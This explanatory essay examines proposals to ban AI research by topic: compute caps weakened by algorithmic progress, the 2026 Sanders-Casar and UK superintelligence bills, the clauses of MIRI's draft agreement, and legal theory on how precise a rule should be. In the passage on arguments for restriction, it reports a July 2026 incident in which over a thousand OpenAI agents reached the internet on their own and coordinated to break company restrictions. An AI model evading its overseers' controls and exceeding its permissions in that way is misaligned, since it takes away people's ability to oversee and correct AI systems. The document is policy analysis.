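# Banning AI research by topic: prohibited lists and how work escapes them

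## Why some proposals ban AI research by topic

Proposals to halt frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day) mostly target the computing power used to build them. Some would also restrict research. A law that restricts research has to define which research it covers, and one way is with a topic list, a legal definition that names subject areas or methods, such as "new architectures" or "optimizers". Each item on the list is called an entry. Governments have long used similar lists to control encryption, drugs, chemical weapons and exported technology, so they have a fair amount of experience with how the lists work and how people get around them.

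### What goes into training a model

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme, called the architecture, for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

Training is the search for good parameter values. A program gives the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The optimizer is the rule that decides how far and which way each parameter moves. The simplest rule is new value = old value − step size × slope of the error. Better optimizers use past slopes to choose the step, and they reach the same error in fewer steps.

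Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. In post-training, developers make it useful, for instance by showing it good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever led to success.

Each addition or multiplication during training is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. By a common rule of thumb, this total is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the 10^25 threshold in one of the bills discussed below.

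### Why a compute cap weakens

A compute cap sets a legal maximum on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model. Caps are attractive because FLOP can be counted, and because very large runs need buildings full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But a model's capability depends on training methods as well as compute, and methods improve. This improvement, usually called algorithmic progress, gives developers more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less.

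In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses a treaty with a compute cap as his main example. He concedes that the cap would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amounts of compute in common use, because better training data and algorithms would still make AI more capable.

A fixed cap on training compute becomes looser as methods improve. If methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a run at a cap of C FLOP can do what would have taken C × g^t FLOP with the methods available when the cap took effect. This larger figure is the run's effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, it rises ninefold in two years, so a developer who obeys a cap of 10^25 FLOP can then train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

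The threefold rate is an assumption, and estimates of the real rate vary widely. A cap would probably lower the real rate, because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, and some improvements only help at scales the cap rules out. Still, any rate above one eventually weakens the cap.

A regulator could respond by lowering the cap as methods improve. To hold effective compute constant for six years at the threefold rate, the limit would have to drop by a factor of 3^6 = 729, from 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 64 of them could finish a run of that size in under a week. Inspectors would then have to look for a few server racks instead of giant data centers. The alternative is to slow the improvement itself by restricting research.

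### Four ways to say what a law forbids

A drafter can define a ban by what a system can do. This is closest to the actual worry, but developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it once it exists, and tests miss some capabilities. A drafter can instead define the ban by training compute, which a developer knows before the run starts, but that definition is subject to the drift just described.

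Restricting resources such as chips, power or buildings is even blunter. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25 (U.S. Senate, 2026) would impose a moratorium on new data centers until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI. It would block data centers intended for hospital records or video streaming as well as those intended for frontier models.

The fourth option is to restrict research by topic. A rule of this kind applies earliest of the four, before there is a system to test or a training run to count, and it is the only one that directly targets g in the formula above. Scientists can check a project against a list before starting it, and funders can do the same with grant applications. The fullest example is a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, which combines a compute cap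 with restrictions on named areas of research.

However, banning research by topic can lead to overbreadth, gaps and relabelling. Suppose a law restricts research on "new optimizers for neural networks" to stop frontier models from becoming cheaper to train. The law is overbroad if it also covers work it was never meant to stop, such as a hospital team adjusting an optimizer so that a small network reads X-rays more reliably. That team would now need legal advice. The law also has a gap, because it does not apply to a frontier laboratory that halves the compute a model needs by filtering its training text in a new way. Relabelling occurs when a group invents a better optimizer but publishes it as a technique for fitting weather models and leaves the language-model experiments to readers. This changes how the work is described without changing its contribution to AI capability.

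Relabelling is likely wherever money is involved. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet the conditions under which a treaty might raise its cap, regardless of the intent behind those conditions. They would have the same incentive to satisfy the wording of an entry on a prohibited list.

### The bills of 2026

In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas based their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on what AI systems can do, but the definition changed within three weeks. The summary accompanying their September 3 announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By September 23, when they introduced the bill, their press release described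 an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to the text reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only equals people at programming, law and translation would arguably fall under the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

The bill also restricts AI by training compute. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before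 public release.

The part of the bill that comes closest to research is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Because the prohibition covers only systems with these traits, it would seem not to apply to a mathematician who works out a better optimizer on paper.

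In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen makes the sharpest criticism of that list's wording. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" (AI that designs and builds better AI) once without defining it, and that the sponsors' own press release says today's models can automate research. By the sponsors' own account, then, the ban covers AI that laboratories already have. I doubt they would see this as an accident, since Casar said in the same release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Schlangen's point is a stronger objection to Casar's assurance, also reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, because how much AI escapes the ban depends on how a court reads "automate".

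Neither chamber has voted on the bill. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were in committee in November 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. They will have a friendlier majority, but the president opposes them and can veto the bill. In an interview released on November 11 and quoted by Reason, Casar called a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republicans.

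The British bill shows what such a narrower rule could look like. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in Parliament. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government backing.

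ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* bans AI systems based on capability, specifically those that could seriously damage national security through their ability to overpower or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It also regulates "precursor resources", which must be measurable and essential to building such a system. Compute is the only resource the minister must specify. Designated suppliers would keep a register of who receives the resource, how much they receive and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. The bill does not set a cap in FLOP.

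The bill also creates a category called "precursor accelerant", which is in effect a list of banned topics. A precursor accelerant is a "technological or scientific objective" that, if achieved, would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The minister must list automated AI research and development, and may add other objectives with Parliament's approval. Anyone who intentionally works on a listed objective faces the same penalties as someone who builds a superintelligence. Individuals face up to life imprisonment, and companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

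The single compulsory entry covers only work aimed at getting AI systems to do AI research with "material autonomy", including designing architectures and training methods, producing training data and designing AI chips. It does not cover people who invent a new architecture themselves, so most of the algorithmic progress that weakens a compute cap could in principle continue, as long as humans did the work.

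The definition of autonomy is also fairly easy to evade. An AI system counts as materially autonomous only if no person specified or approved its objectives, designs or methods before each material stage. A laboratory could have an employee approve each stage and claim that the entry does not cover its work. The bill's definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the accelerant section has no such wording. However, the drafters clearly considered relabelling. A person charged with intentionally facilitating superintelligence cannot plead that the activity was "an adjunct to research for other purposes", or that it was meant to bring benefits.

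### The argument over restricting research

Supporters begin with the concern that humans could lose control of AI. In a speech to Parliament quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sobel said that no company, government or individual knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites an incident in July 2026, when more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. Some people in the industry share the sponsors' concern. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current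 path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

The July incident is decent evidence that laboratories lose control of systems they have already built, but much weaker evidence that anyone should stop a university group from studying optimizers. That conclusion also requires the premise that a limit on systems or compute will fail if methods keep improving, and Finke's concession about caps supports that premise better than the incident does.

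Even people who want limits take the objection from lost benefits seriously. Finke accepts that broad restrictions would forgo some of AI's potential benefits, which is why most proposals include a way to end them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has asked the Senate for an AI agency since 2023, responded to the September 3 announcement before the full text was public. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he is open to a temporary pause, even one of several years, but thinks that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. How much the lost benefits matter depends mostly on the odds of disaster. Delaying a medicine is a minor loss if Scholz is right about the most likely outcome, but a major one if the risk is remote.

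Academic freedom is a bigger concern with topic lists than with the other three kinds of rule, because a topic list can make it an offence to study a question at all. Under a compute cap, for example, researchers can still think about, prove and publish anything as long as they don't run very large experiments. The concern has some basis in the British bill, which makes it a crime to pursue a named scientific objective and lets ministers add objectives later. The bill's supporters can fairly reply that the only objective named so far affects very little of computer science.

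On enforcement, Finke assumes that the countries in a treaty could not physically stop one another's AI development, so the main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to their reputation. He calls this assumption pessimistic. A ban on research is harder to police than a cap, because a data center's electricity use can be detected, while an idea for a better optimizer can be kept in a notebook. I don't think this settles the matter, since large research programmes need salaries, grants and experiments, all of which leave records. A rule that pushes work into hiding also probably slows it down, even where it fails to stop it.

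## The MIRI draft agreement, clause by clause

MIRI has published two versions of its list of restricted research. The older one is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reworked the list in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

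Both texts forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and require governments to report runs above 10^22 FLOP before they start. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement explains that Article VIII restricts research in order to slow progress in both chips and algorithms. Both texts address the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

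### The five entries

Article VIII has five entries in each version, and three of them are the same in both.

| Subject | Treaty | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to "methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements to methods for training general-purpose systems that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute required |
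| Distributed training | Distributed or decentralized methods, and methods optimized for consumer or other widely available hardware | Distributed or decentralized methods that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, and methods optimized to evade the compute thresholds |
| Other kinds of AI | Research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning" | Same |
| Chip manufacturing | Advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components | Same |
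| Chip design | More powerful or more efficient AI chips | Same |

The entries on distributed training and chips mainly protect the inspections. Both texts require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to sit in a declared, monitored building. Distributed training splits one run across many sites, so a developer who did it well could combine clusters that are each too small to be inspected. The drafters also worry that a data center with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide, and that new manufacturing methods could produce chips that nobody tracks. To prevent this, the treaty uses wording broad enough to cover a student who works out how to fine-tune a small model on a gaming computer. The agreement would not restrict that work unless the method was meant to evade the thresholds.

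The agreement restricts only large improvements to training methods. An optimizer that needs 10% less compute falls under the treaty but probably not under the agreement, since few people would call 10% dramatic. But small gains multiply, so seven such improvements in a row leave 0.9^7, or about 48%, of the original compute, and 22 leave about 10%. Article VIII doesn't put a number on "significantly" or "dramatically", set a baseline date, or specify whether to judge each step or the total. This makes it looser than the drafters' commentary, which calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train.

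The opening sentence of Article VIII also changed. The treaty restricts research that meets any one entry. The agreement restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", and introduces the five entries with the word "includes". If a logician builds a theorem prover from hand-written rules, with no machine learning, the treaty restricts her work under the entry on other paradigms. Under the agreement, she could argue that a theorem prover brings nobody materially closer to ASI. However, "includes" suggests that the list is incomplete, so officials could also restrict an unlisted topic if they think it meets the test in the opening sentence.

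The drafters explain their concern about other paradigms in a note on the definition of AI. If an agreement covered only machine learning, researchers might develop new kinds of AI that technically fell outside it. They admit in the same note that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. MIRI's summary omits the entry on other paradigms and mentions only the other four.

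The agreement also permits application-specific research, which the treaty does not mention in Article VIII. Work on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation is unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities "toward ASI levels". Under a second paragraph, such work is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities, with no mention of ASI. A project that makes models slightly more capable in general would pass the first test and fail the second.

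Under the treaty, the hospital team that adjusts an optimizer to read X-rays would need legal advice, because the adjustment might also help frontier models. The agreement probably allows the team's work. It may also allow a company to develop a general method while working on a medical product, depending on how strictly officials read the condition.

### What counts as a method

Article II of both texts defines "methods used to create frontier models" in the same words. Its examples are architectures, optimizers, tokenizer methods (ways of cutting text into tokens), data curation (choosing and cleaning training data), data generation, parallelism strategies (ways of dividing a run among chips) and training algorithms. The definition "includes but is not limited to" these, and it allows for methods not yet invented. It would therefore cover a new way of filtering training text that halved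 a laboratory's compute, while a ban on new optimizers would not.

The treaty uses this phrase in its entry on training methods. The agreement still defines the phrase in Article II, but Article VIII refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which the agreement doesn't define. A company could therefore argue that an architecture is part of a model and not a method for training it, or that choosing data happens before training begins. Those arguments might well fail, since the drafters' commentary gives the transformer as an example of the advances they have in mind. Using the defined phrase in Article VIII would have ruled them out.

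The definition leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, which means writing better instructions for the model. Without this exception, anyone who found a better way to question a chatbot might be doing restricted research. But some progress comes from inference, the stage at which people run a finished model. For example, a program can have a model attempt the same problem a hundred times and return the most common answer, which can improve results without changing any parameters.

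In their commentary on Article VIII, the drafters count advances in inference algorithms, as well as in pre-training and post-training, as progress that a ban has to stop. They write that the agreement uses the terms "development, deployment, or use" because the lines between these stages may blur. But those words appear in the older draft treaty's entry on training methods and not in the agreement's, so the commentary seems to be left over from that draft.

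Restoring the words would not close the gap, because the agreement restricts research that improves methods for creating models. That covers a new architecture that is cheaper to run, but not a better way of picking answers from an existing model. Officials could perhaps restrict work of the second kind under the agreement's opening test, if they found that it materially advanced toward ASI.

### Controlled and prohibited research

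Listing a topic restricts research on it but doesn't automatically ban it. In both texts, the Research Controls division classifies each restricted activity as either controlled or prohibited ("Banned" in the drafts). Governments must monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They may not conduct prohibited research themselves, and they must stop everyone in their jurisdiction from conducting it. Neither text's Article VIII gives criteria for choosing between the two tiers or assigns any of the five entries to one. A scientist who finds her topic on the list therefore knows that her work will at least be monitored, but she has to ask the division whether it is allowed.

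Article VIII also forbids governments from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research. This rules out funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it, as well as supplying controlled tools or chips and facilitating collaboration. The drafters made the clause this broad so that nobody could evade it by splitting a project among countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

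This clause binds governments, so it would affect a private university or a scientist who posts a paper from home only through national law. Article IX requires each country to pass such laws, but its wording doesn't match this clause. It calls for penalties for "conducting" research and does not mention teaching or publishing. It also applies the penalties to all restricted research, including the controlled research that Article VIII allows. This looks like a drafting error, and it appears in both versions.

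Under Article IX, each country also has an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the categories to them, and runs a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Inspectors may interview people who used to work on restricted topics, monitor their employment, and place auditors inside organizations. The treaty on If Anyone Builds It also lets inspectors monitor these people's whereabouts, which one wording of the agreement drops. Auditors would go to projects "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research", among other places, so the drafters evidently expect some restricted work to be relabelled.

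They think this much monitoring may be feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that developing an alternative to machine learning might take only a few researchers with ordinary hardware, which makes the entry on other paradigms the hardest of the five to enforce.

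### Who can change the list

The drafters expect the list of prohibited research to change, and the two versions give different countries the power to change it. The treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, none of which has a veto. If the council cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority decides.

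The agreement's council has only two members at first, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. A staff called the Coalition Technical Body can update most definitions, according to MIRI, but either country can veto its decisions. As written, the veto covers decisions that a particular method is prohibited. More fundamental changes need a formal amendment that both countries must agree to.

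If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change lasts thirty days unless the council approves it for longer. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds a cheap training method that no entry on the list clearly covers. The head of the technical body can restrict the method for thirty days, after which China can end the restriction by withholding its approval. The United States could do the same for an American laboratory. This veto is a serious weakness in a list that has to keep up with new methods, but it may be unavoidable, since neither country seems likely to join an agreement that other governments can rewrite by majority vote.

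The amendment procedure also probably contains an oversight. Article III of the treaty lists Article VIII among the provisions whose technical definitions the staff may propose to change. Article III of the agreement omits Article VIII from that list, although the agreement's Article VIII refers back to Article III for the procedure.

### Carve-outs for training

Article IV of both texts allows carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical staff considers safe. An approved project may train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or its runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may be presumed approved. A carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the 15-member council under the treaty, while under the agreement the technical body grants it and either the United States or China can veto it.

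These carve-outs apply to training runs and do not lift the restrictions on research. A medical company with permission for a very large run could still violate Article VIII by inventing a more efficient way to do it. The agreement permits application-specific research, which would help the company as long as the invention did not make AI more capable in general.

The agreement compensates by tightening Article IV. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an allowlist, which the treaty doesn't have, and American and Chinese inspectors check the training code against the list before approving a run. A developer who invents a method that Article VIII doesn't cover therefore can't use it in a large run until the technical body adds it to the allowlist.

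### A definition by effect

An earlier proposal defines algorithmic progress without a detailed list of topics. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI or improves AI capabilities. The categories "algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques" are so general that whether an advance qualifies depends almost entirely on its effect. A new optimizer, a better way of filtering text and a technique for running finished models would all qualify.

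Miotti's treaty prohibits systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, but does not forbid any of this research. It requires governments to review the threshold at least once a year, because Miotti expects dangerous AI to need less compute over time. One reason he gives is the discovery of new prompting techniques, a kind of progress that MIRI's definition leaves out.

A definition by effect suits this purpose, because when governments meet to lower the cap, they only need to know how far methods have already improved. It works less well as a prohibition, because scientists need to know whether they may start a project, and often nobody can tell how much an idea will help until someone has tried it. The treaty on If Anyone Builds It has the same problem in its entry on training methods, which restricts research using much the same test of better capabilities or efficiency.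 The agreement's qualifiers add to the difficulty, since a scientist would have to predict how much a method would help as well as whether it would help at all.

In their notes on Article IV, the drafters say they cap compute instead of capabilities because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training. Yet under Article VIII, officials would have to predict how a new method would affect capabilities. Efficiency gains are easier to predict, because researchers can train two small models with different methods and compare the compute each one needs, but a gain in small models sometimes disappears in large ones.

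### Objections to the drafting

When MIRI posted the agreement online, one reader welcomed it as a serious attempt to ban research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. He summarised Article VIII as creating a committee to decide what counts as AGI research, which is then banned. But he worried that such a committee would face heavy pressure to loosen the rules and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it hadn't.

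In the MIRI draft, the Research Controls division interprets the categories, sorts research into tiers and proposes changes to the definitions. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. It restricted information about nuclear weapons and fissionable material by default and left a commission to decide what people could publish. Officials also settled that boundary case by case, but they started from subjects a physicist could recognise, such as the production of fissionable material, whereas the MIRI division would start from words like "materially" and "significantly".

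The same reader suggested some firmer tests, which he called bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. The rule could require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions, and not allow one as broad as predicting text. Or it could prohibit any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. Officials could run this second test as an experiment, but it would also catch a lot of harmless work, because a good optimizer for X-ray images may well be a good optimizer for something else.

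One of the drafters replied that the team did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and would probably work on them next. The research that followed dealt mostly with enforcement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but leaves open what research should be restricted. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but some of the checks depend on the definition, since a reviewer can't search training code for prohibited methods without knowing which methods are prohibited.

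Another reader objected to banning AI research at all, because the ban would slow alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Someone else answered that safety researchers who needed more compute could ask the international body for it. Article IV supports that answer for training runs, since it allows carve-outs for safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no equivalent for research. An alignment method that also made models much more capable would be restricted research, and its inventors would depend on the division to classify it as controlled.

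In the United States, the ban on publishing also raises a constitutional problem. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes government classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication. American courts rarely uphold such rules. Restrictions on publishing nuclear information are a weak precedent, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether they are constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The case might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

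## How broad or narrow each entry should be

MIRI's five entries vary widely in granularity, meaning how broad or narrow they are. The one on "paradigms beyond machine learning" covers whole schools of AI research, while the one on distributed training covers a single engineering problem. Drafters have to choose between restricting a lot of harmless work with broad entries and leaving gaps with narrow ones.

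### Five ways to write one entry

Suppose drafters want to stop better optimizers from making frontier models cheaper to train. They could name a field (machine learning), an area within it (the training of neural networks), a family of methods (optimizers for neural networks), or a single technique (such as Adam, an optimizer from 2014 that became the usual choice for language models). Or they could leave out the subject and specify a measurable property, such as a 20% cut in the compute that a language model needs.

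Five projects show how much the choice matters:

- A laboratory invents a new optimizer for language models.
- A student tunes the learning rate, which is the step size in the optimizer's formula, by trying ten values and keeping the best.
- A weather service invents an optimizer for a neural network that forecasts rain.
- A mathematician proves that an existing optimizer converges, meaning that its steps eventually settle down instead of wandering forever.
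- A programmer ports an existing optimizer, rewriting its code to run on another company's chips.

The drafters clearly want to stop the laboratory but have no reason to stop the student, the mathematician or the programmer. Their view of the weather service would depend on whether its optimizer also works on language models.

| Does the entry cover the project? | New language-model optimizer | Learning-rate tuning | Weather-model optimizer | Convergence proof | Software port |
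|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field: "machine learning" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Area: "training of neural networks" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Method family: "optimizers for neural networks" | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Named technique: "Adam and modifications of it" | If it modifies Adam | Unclear | If it modifies Adam | If it concerns Adam | If the code is Adam |
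| Measurable property: "any change that cuts a language model's training compute by 20%" | If it saves enough | If it saves enough | If it saves enough on language models | No | No |

The field entry treats all five projects alike, so whoever issues the permits would decide which ones may go ahead. The area entry is only slightly better. It leaves out people who study finished models, but everyone on this list works on training.

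When an entry names a family of methods, the activity it bans matters as much as the topic. "Research on optimizers" arguably covers the student, the mathematician and the programmer. "Inventing new optimizers" excludes all three and still covers the laboratory. It also covers the weather service, because the narrower wording doesn't distinguish work by its purpose.

The entry on Adam is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to avoid. A laboratory could switch to Muon, a newer optimizer that works on a different principle and would fall outside the entry, and would lose nothing by doing so.

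The measurable property comes closest to what the drafters want, but it needs a baseline. A student who starts from a badly chosen learning rate can easily save 20% by finding a good one. In optimizer research, a new method can look better than an old one only because nobody tuned the old one properly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that researchers long considered plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, roughly the simple rule that Adam improves on) inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, and they cite later work that found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. Under a 20% rule, whether Adam counted as restricted research could therefore depend on how well someone had tuned SGD.

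The breadth of an entry also depends on its unit of measurement. A rule that counts FLOP doesn't cover the software port, because the new chips perform the same arithmetic. But it would also miss FlashAttention, a way of computing part of the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. A rule about cost would cover FlashAttention and probably the port.

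Drafters can combine levels. MIRI's agreement does so in its entry on training methods, which joins an area to a property.

### What breadth costs

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose scientists publish 30,000 machine learning papers in a year, and 300 of them make frontier AI noticeably cheaper or more capable. Drafters are choosing between a broad entry and a narrow one.

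| | Broad entry | Narrow entry |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that matter, caught | 285 | 150 |
| Papers that matter, missed | 15 | 150 |
| Other papers caught | 5,940 | 297 |
| Share of caught papers that matter | about 5% | about 34% |

About 19 in every 20 papers that the broad entry catches are harmless. The entry catches 95% of the important papers and only 20% of the harmless ones, but the harmless papers outnumber the important ones by 99 to 1. Any entry that targets rare work in a large field will have this problem unless it catches only a tiny share of the harmless papers.

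Moving from the narrow entry to the broad one catches 135 more important papers and 5,643 more harmless ones, or about 42 harmless papers for each important one. Someone who takes the danger seriously could easily accept that ratio if the researchers behind the harmless papers only had to fill in a form, but might not if those researchers faced prosecution.

This suggests using a broad entry to decide which work officials review, and a narrower test to decide what they prohibit. Suppose officials review all 6,225 papers under the broad entry and correctly judge 95% of the papers that matter and 95% of the harmless ones. They would then prohibit about 271 papers that matter, nearly twice as many as under the narrow entry, and 297 harmless ones, the same number as under the narrow entry. If each review took one working day, the broad entry would require about 28 full-time reviewers, compared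 with two for the narrow entry.

The arrangement depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy, though. If they were right only 80% of the time, they would prohibit 228 papers that matter and 1,188 others, so about 84% of the prohibited papers would be harmless. Even 80% may be optimistic for officials who have to judge a method before anyone has tried it at scale.

Counting papers this way also gives all 300 important ones equal weight. If one of the 150 that the narrow entry misses matters more than the rest combined, the entry has failed almost completely, even though it catches half of them.

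### What legal theory predicts

Lawmakers in other fields also have to choose how broad or narrow to make a rule, and legal scholars have studied that choice in some detail. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver separates three qualities that people often lump together when they call a rule precise. A rule is transparent if its audience agrees on what the words mean, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the rulemaker wanted.

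His example is a rule about when airline pilots have to stop flying. A rule that grounds them on their sixtieth birthday is clear, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave some dangerous ones in the air. A rule against flying with an "unreasonable risk of an accident" is close to the rule's purpose, but people will disagree about who poses such a risk. A rulemaker could instead publish tables of every disqualifying combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on. The tables might be clear and accurate, but they would be laborious to use.

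The entry "Optimizers for neural networks" resembles the birthday rule, since most researchers would agree on what an optimizer is. The MIRI agreement's test of whether research would "materially advance toward ASI" resembles the rule about unreasonable risk. An equivalent of the tables might list the permitted compute saving for each size and type of model, and scientists would then need to run a series of experiments to find out which row applied to them.

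Diver doubts that exceptions can make a rule both clear and suited to its purpose. A waiver for pilots who are "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again, while a waiver for those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. An exception for medical AI has the same problem. "Work that mainly benefits patients" is vague, and "work done in a hospital" is clear but would exempt a language-model laboratory that rented space in one. Diver also finds that listing the factors officials should consider adds little clarity unless the rule states how much weight each one gets.

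He compares wordings by adding up their costs, using a classification loosely based on Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). The costs arise when people don't comply, when the rule gives wrong results in either direction, when rulemakers gather information and reach agreement, and when everyone has to apply the rule. The best wording has the greatest net benefit after subtracting these costs.

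The more often an entry will be applied, the more drafting time it justifies, because drafters mostly write it once, while scientists and officials have to interpret it in every case. If a committee spends an extra 2,000 hours making an entry clearer, and this saves each scientist who consults it one hour, the time is recovered after 2,000 consultations. In a field with 30,000 papers a year, that could happen within weeks. The extra drafting is less worthwhile if new methods force the committee to start again every year.

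Diver uses this framework to predict what kind of wording rulemakers will want. He expects clear rules where violations are harmful and easy to conceal, and where officials handle many cases. He expects flexible or intricate rules where mistakes are especially harmful, such as in the regulation of speech. He expects vague rules where many people with different values have to agree on the text, because vague wording leaves less to agree on.

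A ban on AI research fits all of these descriptions. A better optimizer is easy to conceal, and thousands of projects would need a decision, so scientists and inspectors would both want clear entries. But wrongly suppressing a paper restricts speech and loses the paper's benefits, and governments negotiating a treaty would find it easier to agree on a word like "significantly" than on a percentage. The theory therefore doesn't point to one level of detail, but it does explain why an international list would tend to be vague even though the people who have to follow it would be better off with clear language.

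According to Diver's comparison of prohibitions and licences, rulemakers tend to write prohibitions clearly, because the public has to follow them, and criteria for licences more loosely, because those mainly guide officials. For AI research, this would mean defining prohibited work clearly enough for a scientist to apply the entry alone, and giving officials looser criteria for deciding whether to permit controlled work. MIRI's draft instead uses the same five entries for both tiers.

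Diver also describes an experiment that drafters could run before a law is passed, in which they give a sample of the rule's audience some hypothetical cases and ask whether the rule applies. Agreement among the respondents measures transparency, their agreement with the rulemaker measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. To test the optimizer entry, drafters could show the five projects above to a hundred machine learning researchers. If 95 of them said that the entry covered the weather service, which the drafters had meant to exempt, the entry would be transparent but not congruent. Diver considers such measures expensive proxies, but the expense seems justified for a law that could send people to prison.

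### The Commerce Department's AI list

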